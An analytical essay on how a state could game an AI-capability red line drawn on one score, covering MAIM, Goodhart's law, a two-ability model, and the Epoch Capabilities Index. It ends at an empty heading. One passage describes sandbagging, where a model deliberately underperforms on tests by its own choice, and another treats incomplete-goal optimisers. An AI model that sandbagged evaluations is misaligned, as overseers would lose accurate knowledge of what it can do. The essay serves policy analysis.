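# Gaming a red line drawn on a single measure of AI capability

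## Red lines on AI capability and the scores proposed for them

A red line on AI capability is a stated limit on another country's AI programme, backed by a threat to punish or disable the programme if it exceeds the limit. The state that draws the line needs a way to tell when it has been crossed, and the simplest is a number, such as a test score or the amount of computing power used to train a model. The rival state can then try to work around that number.

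Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will build a model scoring above 150 on some overall scale of AI ability. One of them then announces a model at 148. Its laboratories have also built a specialised system for breaking into computer networks, a skill that has little weight in the score. They run 100,000 copies of the 148 model continuously on AI research, and the number of copies doesn't affect the score at all. The programme is within the limit but more dangerous than anything the other side thought it was permitting.

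The measure is the quantity on which a state draws its red line. It could be a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. A benchmark might consist of several hundred programming problems, with a point for each program that runs correctly. Another option is a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. All such numbers are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people act to influence it. For example, a school whose funding depends on exam results can raise them by drilling pupils on old papers, but the results are then a worse measure of what the pupils know.

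### What a red line does

Deterrence means threatening another party with consequences so that it decides against an action. The red line is the point that triggers those consequences. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses Taiwan as an example. The unwanted action is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island, the implicit red line is the start of such an attack, and the threat is possible American military intervention together with severe economic harm. The United States deliberately keeps its exact response vague, but the red line is fairly clear because both governments would know whether troops had crossed the strait.

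AI ability has no equivalent moment. If a country's best score climbs from 140 to 160 over eighteen months, nothing new happens at 150. A state can still draw its red line there, much as a town sets a speed limit, and arbitrary limits do sometimes hold. But a town has police and courts, and it risks little by fining a driver. A state that responds to a score of 151 with sabotage may start a war over one point, and its rival knows this. MIRI describes the resulting tactic, known in strategy as salami slicing, in which the rival advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify the response. MIRI's example is the help that AI models give to AI researchers, which it expects to grow smoothly rather than in jumps.

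### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) sets out the best-known plan to deter AI development by threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt, using methods that range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical strikes on datacentres.

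The argument is that a state making such a bid may lose control of its AI, which endangers everybody, or keep control, which leaves its rivals at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have reason to act first. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, though keeping it stable would require escalation ladders that each side has explained to the other, datacentres sited far from cities, and some transparency about what happens inside them.

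The choice of measure depends on what exactly they fear. Their list of possible "superweapons" includes a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure, sensing good enough to find nuclear submarines or mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence that would remove an enemy's ability to strike back. They also fear superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which they think would lead quickly to every later military invention. Only superintelligence is a level of general ability. A country might develop one of the others with a system that does poorly on most benchmarks.

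The proposal does not specify where the line should be, a vagueness that critics have debated at length, but it openly acknowledges the difficulty. It divides the tasks of AI policy into "tame" technical problems, which have clear criteria for success, and "wicked" ones, where each attempted solution can create new problems. It classifies preparing a cyberattack on a datacentre as tame. The wicked problems include defining escalation thresholds, monitoring rival projects and adapting verification as AI changes.

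MIRI quotes a post in which Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as a red line. Thousands of AIs would do the work of AI researchers and so improve their own successors, a process that he and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks expects it to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* also names "critical capabilities", including highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research and development. These examples describe things an AI might do, so before one can be used as a trigger, somebody has to specify what observation would count as crossing the line.

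### Seven conditions, and the one that a gameable measure fails

MIRI's essay, published in April 2025, draws on the general literature on deterrence for a checklist, and then holds MAIM against it. In slightly different words, deterrence works if:

1. the rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the state that draws the line can monitor it;
3. that state can communicate the line clearly;
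4. it is credibly able to carry out its threat;
5. it is credibly willing to do so;
6. the threatened cost exceeds what the rival stands to gain;
7. the rival responds to costs and benefits.

A single score looks attractive as a red line because it is clear and may also be easy to monitor. A rule such as "no model above 150" is short enough to state in a diplomatic note, whereas "no fully automated AI research" needs pages of definition, and a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell whether humans in a laboratory were still contributing to the research.

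The problem is with the first condition, which requires *m(x)* > *m\** for every AI programme *x* that the threatening state wants to prevent. Here *m(x)* is the value that the measure takes for *x*, and *m\** is the limit. A measure is gameable when the rival can find an unwanted programme with *m(x)* ≤ *m\**, such as the model at 148 in the opening example. A harsher threat does not help, because the rival never triggers it. A lower limit may help, but it also catches harmless programmes, and no limit is low enough if the rival can hold the score down at will.

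MIRI objects to a red line at automated AI research mainly because of its timing. Waiting until AIs can already automate that research means responding as late as possible, and some people expect recursive self-improvement to move too fast for anyone to notice and act. The gap between an acceptable use, such as AI writing software on its own, and a decisive weapon could be very short. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make automated research possible, brings other problems, each of which is relevant to scores.

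AI abilities tend to advance broadly. A model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody aimed for that. MIRI takes this as a reason why a red line would also have to be broad, and would catch much ordinary progress. The same pattern is the best argument for using a single score, because if abilities rise together, one number can stand in for many. Developers also have trouble predicting how good their next model will be, even in one narrow field, so a rival might cross a line without planning to. And a model keeps improving after its training ends, as people refine it further or connect it to tools and to software that lets it work through long tasks, so a score from March may understate what the same model can do in September.

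A foreign government has to monitor all this from a distance. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that the state could monitor only after it had secured the inspections.

The essay's doubts about the threat of sabotage also affect how a measure would work in practice. Sabotaging a training run may only delay the developer, who can go back to a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. If sabotage only causes delay, the threatening state has to add wider punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation, against a rival that may believe its survival depends on developing advanced AI first. A government in that position will want an unmistakable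 violation before it acts, which a score of 148 against a limit of 150 doesn't provide.

### The measures on offer

A red line could apply to an AI programme's inputs or its outputs. MIRI prefers inputs, and its alternative to MAIM sets the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

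The standard input measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. An outsider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each, the fraction of that speed achieved and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Much of the measure's appeal is that large datacentres are hard to hide. Some draft treaties would cap training compute.

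The United States already limits China's access to AI chips by a related measure, chip performance. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, remains the most advanced one that China can buy under licence, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas datacentres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Export controls are not a red line in the sense of MAIM, since they withhold a good rather than threaten an attack, but they are an existing limit on a measurable input between the same two states.

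Among measures of output, a capability index is the broadest and the closest to the hypothetical scale of 150. Plans to pace AI progress, such as the AI Futures Project's, also need some gauge of progress. Dangerous-capability tests are narrower and check for particular abilities that worry governments, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or guiding laboratory work on viruses. These tests are the closest match to the "critical capabilities" in the MAIM paper.

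The last candidate is the speed-up of AI research, meaning how much faster the work goes with AI than without it. If a laboratory does in four months what would otherwise have taken twelve, the speed-up is three. This measure is closer to Hendrycks's example of a red line than any test score is, because it concerns what the whole programme achieves rather than one model's answers. It is also the hardest of the five for a foreign observer to estimate, because nobody runs the same laboratory both with and without AI to compare the results, and the company holds the records that would support an estimate.

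### Where the talks stand

As of December 2026, no public agreement between Washington and Beijing includes any of these measures. During President Trump's visit to China in May, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They held the first round in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi's subsequent summit in Washington produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and plans for another dialogue in November, but no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

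Neither the dialogue nor the channel sets any limits. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that they come without enforcement or verification, and treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, discusses the usual precedent, the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987, which pass messages but set no limits.

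Even the incident channel had no public threshold in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that official statements did not define a reportable incident, name who would staff the channel or set out what should follow an alert. Governments that have not yet told the public what counts as an incident are probably not close to agreeing on a numerical threshold for capability. There is also no public sign that the November dialogue took place as a separate event.

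Trump and Xi met again that month, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement restricts only how AI is used, so a country could honour it fully while building AI of any strength. The red lines that American and Chinese security experts have proposed also restrict use. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists keeping nuclear systems off limits and keeping consequential cyberattacks under human control. The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

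### Three ways to game a line

No rival has yet had an agreed AI threshold to game, so the evidence on how rivals would behave has to come from limits on weapons, controls on chips, how AI companies treat benchmarks, and formal models. This evidence points to three ways a rival might game a threshold.

A rival can shift its effort to capabilities that the limit does not count. This is called substitution, and it defeats the requirement that the unwanted action must cross the line. A rival can also influence the test so that the model scores below its real ability. The most obvious form is sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms, either by the developer's arrangement or by the model's own choice. A less obvious form is weak elicitation, in which the testers make too little effort, through prompts, tools or further training, to bring out what the model can do. Both undermine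 monitoring. Or the rival can dispute what a bad result shows, by arguing that the test was flawed, that the score exceeds the limit by less than the margin of error, or that the model was only a research prototype. This weakens the other side's will to act, and it may need to work only until the programme is finished.

Unlike sandbagging, which depends on a secret that can leak, substitution can be done openly. A rival can publish everything it does, invite inspectors to confirm its score, and still reach the capability the red line was meant to prevent.

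## How a limit on one measure redirects a rival's effort

A rival loses little by obeying a red line if it can put the effort it saves to almost equally good use. A mathematical model with two abilities is enough to calculate this loss. The numbers in the model are illustrative and don't come from any real AI programme.

### A rival with two abilities

Let *a* stand for the ability that the red line limits and *b* for an ability that it leaves out. In the earlier example of the model at 148, *a* would be the overall score and *b* the skill at breaking into computer networks. The rival has a fixed budget of money, researchers and computing power, and can reach any combination that satisfies

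*a*² + *b*² ≤ 10,000.

A rival that puts its whole budget into one ability reaches 100 in it and 0 in the other. Returns diminish because reaching a given level in an ability uses the square of that level in budget units. Moving from 10 to 11 uses 21 units, while moving from 90 to 91 uses 181.

The rival wants strategic value, *V*, to which a point of *b* contributes a little more than a point of *a*:

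*V* = 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*.

With no red line, the rival does best at *a* = 60 and *b* = 80. That combination uses the whole budget (3,600 + 6,400) and gives *V* = 36 + 64 = 100.

The other state draws its line at *a* = 40 and backs it with a threat credible enough that the rival obeys. Holding *a* at 40 takes 1,600 of the budget and leaves 8,400 for *b*, which rises to √8,400, or about 91.7. Strategic value is then 24 + 73.3, or about 97.3. The rival's score, *a*, has fallen by a third, but its strategic value has fallen by less than 3 per cent. Its skill at network attacks, *b*, has risen by almost 15 per cent, so if the threatening state feared those attacks, the red line has left that state worse off.

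The loss is small because the rival had already balanced the two abilities. At *a* = 60 and *b* = 80, the last unit of budget adds as much value in one as in the other, since otherwise the rival would have moved it. Losing the first few points of *a* to a limit therefore barely lowers *V*, and a line at 50 lowers it by only 0.7. The loss per point grows as the limit tightens, but even a complete ban on *a* would leave the rival with *b* = 100 and *V* = 80.

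An observer who knows only the score will underestimate the rival's strategic value. Before the red line, that value would have been five-thirds of the score whatever the rival's budget, and the observer could have learned this ratio from experience. With the line in place, the rival's score is 40 and its true value is 97, but the old ratio gives about 67.

### When one ability depends on the other

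So far the rival has been able to raise *b* as far as its budget allows, whatever happens to *a*. That is unlikely to hold completely. Breaking into networks takes programming and reasoning, which general benchmarks also measure, so a model that is poor at those will probably not be an outstanding hacker. A simple way to include this is to let the unmeasured ability run at most 30 points ahead of the measured one:

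*b* ≤ *a* + 30.

The rival's original choice of 60 and 80 still satisfies this condition. With the line at 40, however, *b* cannot go above 70, and *V* is 24 + 56 = 80. The rival now loses a fifth of its strategic value because of the limit, and its skill at network attacks is lower than before the line. It has no use for 3,500 units of its budget, which is more than a third. The observer's estimate of 67 is still too low, but by 13 points instead of 31.

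| Limit on *a* | *b* if independent | *V* if independent | *b* if at most *a* + 30 | *V* if at most *a* + 30 | *V* inferred from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rival picks 60) | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 86.6 | 99.3 | 80 | 94 | 83 |
| 40 | 91.7 | 97.3 | 70 | 80 | 67 |
| 20 | 98.0 | 90.4 | 50 | 52 | 33 |
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 30 | 24 | 0 |

The outcome depends on *k*, the most by which the unmeasured ability can exceed the measured one, so that *b* ≤ *a* + *k*. Under a line at 40, strategic value is 56 + 0.8*k*, until *k* reaches about 52 and the budget becomes the constraint again. With the same threat behind it, the line lowers *b*, the ability that worries the other state, from the 80 that the rival would otherwise have chosen if *k* is below 40, and raises it if *k* is above 40.

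In the model, a rival obeys the line if the penalty for crossing it is worse than the loss from staying below it. A penalty worth more than 2.7 points of *V* is enough when the two abilities are independent, but it has to exceed 20 points when they move together within 30 points. A rival may therefore accept a limit readily because the limit hardly affects it, so its obedience is weak evidence that deterrence has worked.

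The model compares end points and ignores the months a laboratory would lose in moving people and computing power to new work, a delay that would help the threatening state. The line would also have more effect if *a* counted for more than *b*. If a point of *a* were worth 0.8 and a point of *b* 0.6, a line at 40 would bring an otherwise unrestricted rival down from 100 to 87, even if the abilities were independent. But *k* need not stay fixed. A rival under a limit has a reason to look for ways of building *b* without *a*, for example by training specialised systems, and each success makes the line less effective. A model of this kind cannot show how closely AI abilities actually move together. That has to be measured from benchmark data.

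### Results on pay and on incomplete goals

Economists met the same problem in the design of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Their running example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills that standardised exams test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

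The argument needs the tasks to compete. In the main version of the model, the worker has a single pool of attention, the personal cost of supplying it depends only on the total, and each further hour costs more than the last. More attention to one task then makes attention to every other task more expensive. Under these assumptions, an employer should weaken the reward for a measured task as its competitors become harder to measure. One of the propositions concerns a building contractor whose attention to detail and helpful advice are impossible to measure but essential, in the sense that the job is worth nothing without them. The best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. (The proof also assumes that the contractor will do some work without any bonus.)

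The result reverses when the tasks help each other. If the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus for the measured one has the same sign as

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the employer's gains from slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, *C*₁₂ is positive and the bonus shrinks. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should grow. The condition *b* ≤ *a* + 30 is a crude form of the second case, since nobody can raise *b* far without also raising *a*. The value of a bonus or a red line on one measure therefore depends on whether the unmeasured activity competes with the measured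 one or relies on it.

An employer has remedies that a foreign government lacks. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong bonus for the first worker doesn't draw attention away from the other tasks. They also recommend forbidding more outside activities in jobs where performance is hard to measure, on the assumption that a complete ban is easier to enforce than a partial limit. For example, an office can forbid personal telephone calls more easily than it can limit them to 2 per cent of working hours. A state cannot reorganise its rival's laboratories, but the comparison between a ban and a partial limit is also relevant to arms control.

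Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove related results about an AI system with an incomplete goal. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the system's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the system cannot raise every attribute at once. Their first theorem states that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, so it would not yet have settled.

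Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four cannot add up to more than 100, the same kind of budget as in the two-ability model. When the system maximises only revenue and engagement, the designer's total benefit rises at first, then falls. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

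An attribute at its minimum may still be tolerable, so a second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation ends in a state worse than any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. The second condition broadly holds when each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it requires, the more of it there already is.

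The recommender reduces the attributes that its goal omits, whereas a rival capped by a red line puts more effort into the abilities that the line does not measure. The theorems therefore do not carry over directly, and they do not imply that a capped rival will end up stronger than an uncapped one. But the reasoning behind the first proof still applies: an optimiser will not leave freed resources idle if it can use them to advance its goal.

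Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that regularly updating the system's goal can keep the person gaining. At each interval, the person checks which attributes now matter most relative to the resources they require, and gives the system a new goal based on them. The equivalent for a red line would be to redraw it whenever the rival shifts its effort. But the proof assumes that the person sees the whole state of the world, that the system accepts each new goal, and that the system changes the world slowly relative to the pace of updates. A rival government has strong reason to hide *b* and may refuse a new line after agreeing to the old one.

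### A ceiling in place of a target

Goodhart's law usually describes people who push a measure up. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. Companies that tune a product to a benchmark are also trying to raise a score, by milder means. A rival under a red line instead wants to keep its score below the limit.

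Low scores are much easier to produce than high ones. A pupil who can do a sum can always write down a wrong answer. The formula for the best bonus can call for a negative one, which penalizes good measured results, as a red line does. But Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if workers can always lower their measured performance without any loss to themselves, it can be best to offer no incentive at all, even if the measure is perfectly reliable. Workers would otherwise avoid the penalty by lowering their scores.

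Gaming a cap also produces scores that understate a model's capability, whereas ordinary gaming inflates them. Somebody who suspects ordinary gaming will mark a high score down, but somebody watching a rival under a cap should treat the score as a minimum. An understated score is also harder to discover. Customers notice when a product with an excellent score disappoints them, but outsiders may not learn that a model is better than its score until the rival uses it. Evidence that AI companies inflate their benchmark results shows that scores respond to effort, but not how well a developer could hold them down, so it is only partial evidence about red lines.

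Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which a measure diverges from a goal. In their basic set-up, a regulator accepts every state of the world that scores at or above a threshold. With a red line, the regulator accepts every state at or below the threshold, so each mechanism needs to be checked for a maximum score instead of a minimum.

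Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the measure equals the true quantity plus random error, then choosing the highest scores also favours errors that raise the score. Under a ceiling, the rival wants errors that lower it. Suppose a model's true level is 155, the limit is 150 and the test has a standard error of 5 points. A single test puts the model under the limit about 16 per cent of the time. If the rival can run ten independent tests and report the lowest, the chance is about 82 per cent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, suggests that this is the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows the spread of the errors can correct for them using Bayes' rule. An inspector would also have to know how many tests the rival had run.

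The correction is less reassuring when large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds that Goodhart's law is very weak if the errors follow a normal distribution. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the law becomes strong, and among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower true value. A ceiling is vulnerable to errors in the other direction, which make a score too low. The equivalent of the strong case would be a rare design whose ability the measure greatly understates, such as a specialised hacking system with poor general scores, and a rival would look for one.

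Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves a system outside the range in which the link between measure and goal was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant describe it in terms of extreme scores. A ceiling prevents those, but the mix of abilities can still become extreme while the score stays ordinary. In the two-ability model, *b* is 1.3 times *a* before the line and 2.3 times *a* after it. The observer who infers a value of 67 is applying a pattern from programmes that were free to grow in every direction to one that is not.

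In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to track, even if the regulator understood that link perfectly beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they change the wind. A red line has a similar effect. Before the line is drawn, a rival's score and its strategic value rise together because both depend on the budget. Once the rival is at the limit, the score is 40 whatever the budget, so the threatening state can no longer use it to track the rival's growth. If the rival doubles its budget to 20,000 and the abilities are independent, *b* goes to about 136 and *V* to about 132, with no change in the score.

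A red line changes the score only through the rival's response, so the main mechanism is adversarial Goodhart, in which another party with different aims breaks the link between the measure and what it is meant to track, by any of the routes above. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between agents who exploit a measure without any incentive from the regulator and agents who change their behaviour because of one. They call the second case a cobra effect, after the story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect it. Gaming a red line is a cobra effect, because the rival had no reason to care about its score until the other state attached a punishment to it.

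### How states treat the gaps in a red line

All of this assumes a government will look for the gap as methodically as an optimiser in a model does. The best evidence that governments behave this way comes from disputes over territory. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes a crisis as a contest between a challenger trying to make gains on its own and an adversary setting red lines to stop it. The challenger's typical move is the fait accompli, in which it takes a limited gain without permission and hopes the other side will relent instead of escalating. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares this with a robber who grabs a wallet without making a demand or a threat, betting that the owner will not fight to get it back.

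Altman argues that states often win crises by finding ways to advance without attacking. The older view is that they win by convincing each other that they are willing to fight. Altman's evidence comes from declassified documents on the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In Berlin, the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to the western sectors, which left the Western powers to decide whether to shoot first. They flew supplies over the blockade, which left the Soviet Union with the same decision.

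The record of land seizures fits this account. Altman finds that since 1918, states have gained land far more often by fait accompli than by forcing another state to hand it over. Two-thirds of the seizures were in grey areas, either islands between two countries or stretches of border whose position was ambiguous. These seizures seldom led to war. Altman finds that only one of the 36 island seizures since 1918 did, Argentina's of the Falklands, and that no third party ever fired a shot to defend the victim. On this view, a state that can credibly deter an all-out attack may still be unable to deter a small gain. That is a problem for MAIM, whose threat is less believable against a few extra points on a test than against an open bid for dominance.

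Land is an imperfect guide to technology, however. The data include only seizures that happened, so they omit clear lines that deterred everybody. The two-thirds figure is therefore not the chance that a weak line will fail, although the concentration of seizures in grey areas is hard to dismiss because clear borders probably far outnumber disputed islands. A land seizure is also public and happens on ground that somebody else claims, whereas an AI programme grows inside the rival's own borders, possibly unseen, and the threatening state would have to cross those borders to respond. That should make a line on AI easier to game than a line on land. But the size of the potential loss could make gaming harder. Altman considers the fait accompli viable only when the challenger's aims are limited, because the victim must prefer a small loss to fighting. A state that believes its rival is about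 to gain permanent dominance may not consider the loss small, and unlike the owner of an island, it could not hope to reverse that loss later.

Salami slicing, in which one state repeatedly takes small pieces of territory from another, is surprisingly rare. There have been only a handful of cases since 1918, including Germany's expansion in the 1930s and the occupation of the Spratly Islands by several countries. This is only slightly reassuring about AI, because AI progress comes in small steps whether or not anyone plans it that way.

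Limits on nuclear programmes are a closer comparison, since they too concern technical work inside a country's borders. *Red Lines and Green Lights* (Lebovic, 2016) argues that a preference for tangible indicators has misled the United States and its allies when they set such limits. It argues that the same preference misled American debates about the Soviet arsenal, which focused on numbers and paid too little attention to Soviet goals. A capability score is attractive because it is tangible, but it carries the same risk, since two rivals that both score 40 look identical even if their plans for *b* are entirely different.

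In Altman's theory, a red line is especially open to a fait accompli if it is incomplete, unverifiable, imprecise or arbitrary. An incomplete line blocks some routes to the unwanted gain and leaves others open. A limit on reprocessing plutonium, for instance, does not stop a rival from building a bomb with enriched uranium. Substitution exploits this weakness, which is the only one of the four in the two-ability model. In that model the threat is credible, no one falsifies the score and the limit is exact, yet a rival with independent abilities still keeps 97 per cent of its strategic value.

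If the threatening state cannot verify what the rival has done, the rival can influence the test, by sandbagging or weak elicitation, with little risk of exposure. Imprecision, meaning doubt about which actions count as a crossing, lets the rival dispute the result. Even with a numerical limit such as 150, the result can still be disputed because the score has a margin of error.

Arbitrariness is the hardest weakness for a numerical red line to avoid, because nothing distinguishes the chosen number from nearby ones in the way that a coastline or the first shot of a war stands out. This weakness does not correspond to any single way of gaming the line, but it makes disputes over results easier for the rival to win, because the rival can accept the score and still deny that it justifies an attack.

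## Whether one score can stand for AI capability

How much a red line on one score constrains a rival depends on how closely real AI abilities move together, which the two-ability model did not establish. Benchmark results give some evidence, and at first sight they support using a single score.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared model rankings across more than a dozen benchmarks. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks of the same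 kind.

Researchers extract the common component, or general factor, with principal component analysis. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. This sum is the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With two benchmarks on the same scale and a positive correlation *r* between their scores, the first component is their average, and it holds (1 + *r*)/2 of the total variance. If *r* is 0.73, this single number holds 86.5 per cent of the variance.

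Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that three components accounted for about 97 per cent of the variance in scores on a set of standard benchmarks. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they derived the components from 77 models and seven benchmarks, then used them to predict results on complex tasks outside those seven. They fitted the predictions only to weaker performances, but still forecast stronger ones better than methods based on training compute or model size.

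Greg Burnham's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, analyses newer and harder benchmarks and reports that the first component explains about half the variance. The earlier figure of 97 per cent is higher, but it took three components and covered a less varied set of tests. If 30 benchmarks had nothing in common, a typical component would explain about 3 per cent. Every benchmark had a positive weight on the first component, and the weights were similar in size.

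The number of factors researchers find depends on the tests and models they include. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method of evaluating AI, cites two studies from 2023 that found three factors and one factor respectively. It attributes the conflict partly to tests that covered too narrow a range of abilities. A general factor therefore describes performance on a particular set of benchmarks and cannot capture an ability that nobody tested.

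### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Models released years apart have seldom taken the same tests, because a benchmark stops being useful once most models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, present the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which deals with this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

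score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability moves past that point.

Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 120, so its capability is also 120. A second model scores 88 per cent on the same benchmark. If the benchmark has a slope of 0.1, the second model's capability is 20 points higher, at 140. The second model scores 12 per cent on a hard benchmark with the same slope, so that benchmark's difficulty is 20 points above the model's capability, at 160. A new model scores 50 per cent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 160. The new model is 40 points ahead of the old one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

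A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known results. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For the public index, Epoch rescales the estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scores 150. The index has no maximum.

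In late October, the leading scores were 169 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 168 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. In November, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 and found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. The limit of 150 in the opening example would have stopped AI progress at about the level of August 2025.

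The index fits the data well for such a simple measure. Ho and colleagues found that, on average, it explained 81 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. They also compared it with the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of that time, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. A foreign government that could know only one number about a rival's model would learn more from the index than from a typical benchmark.

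But the scale is awkward for a treaty. Epoch AI warns in its guide to the index that a model's value may shift slightly when Epoch adds other models and tests, even if the model's own results have not changed. Lee reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October they were 169 and 166. New results for the two models may explain part of the rise, but under a limit of 168, Astra would have gone from legal to illegal with no change to the model. The two states could avoid this by freezing the list of benchmarks and the calculation, but the benchmarks would become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models.

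A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because assumptions in the statistical model determine the size of a step in both. Epoch notes that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. At the index's launch, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. The index also leaves out speed and price, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and both affect how many copies of a model a laboratory can run.

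### Uneven profiles

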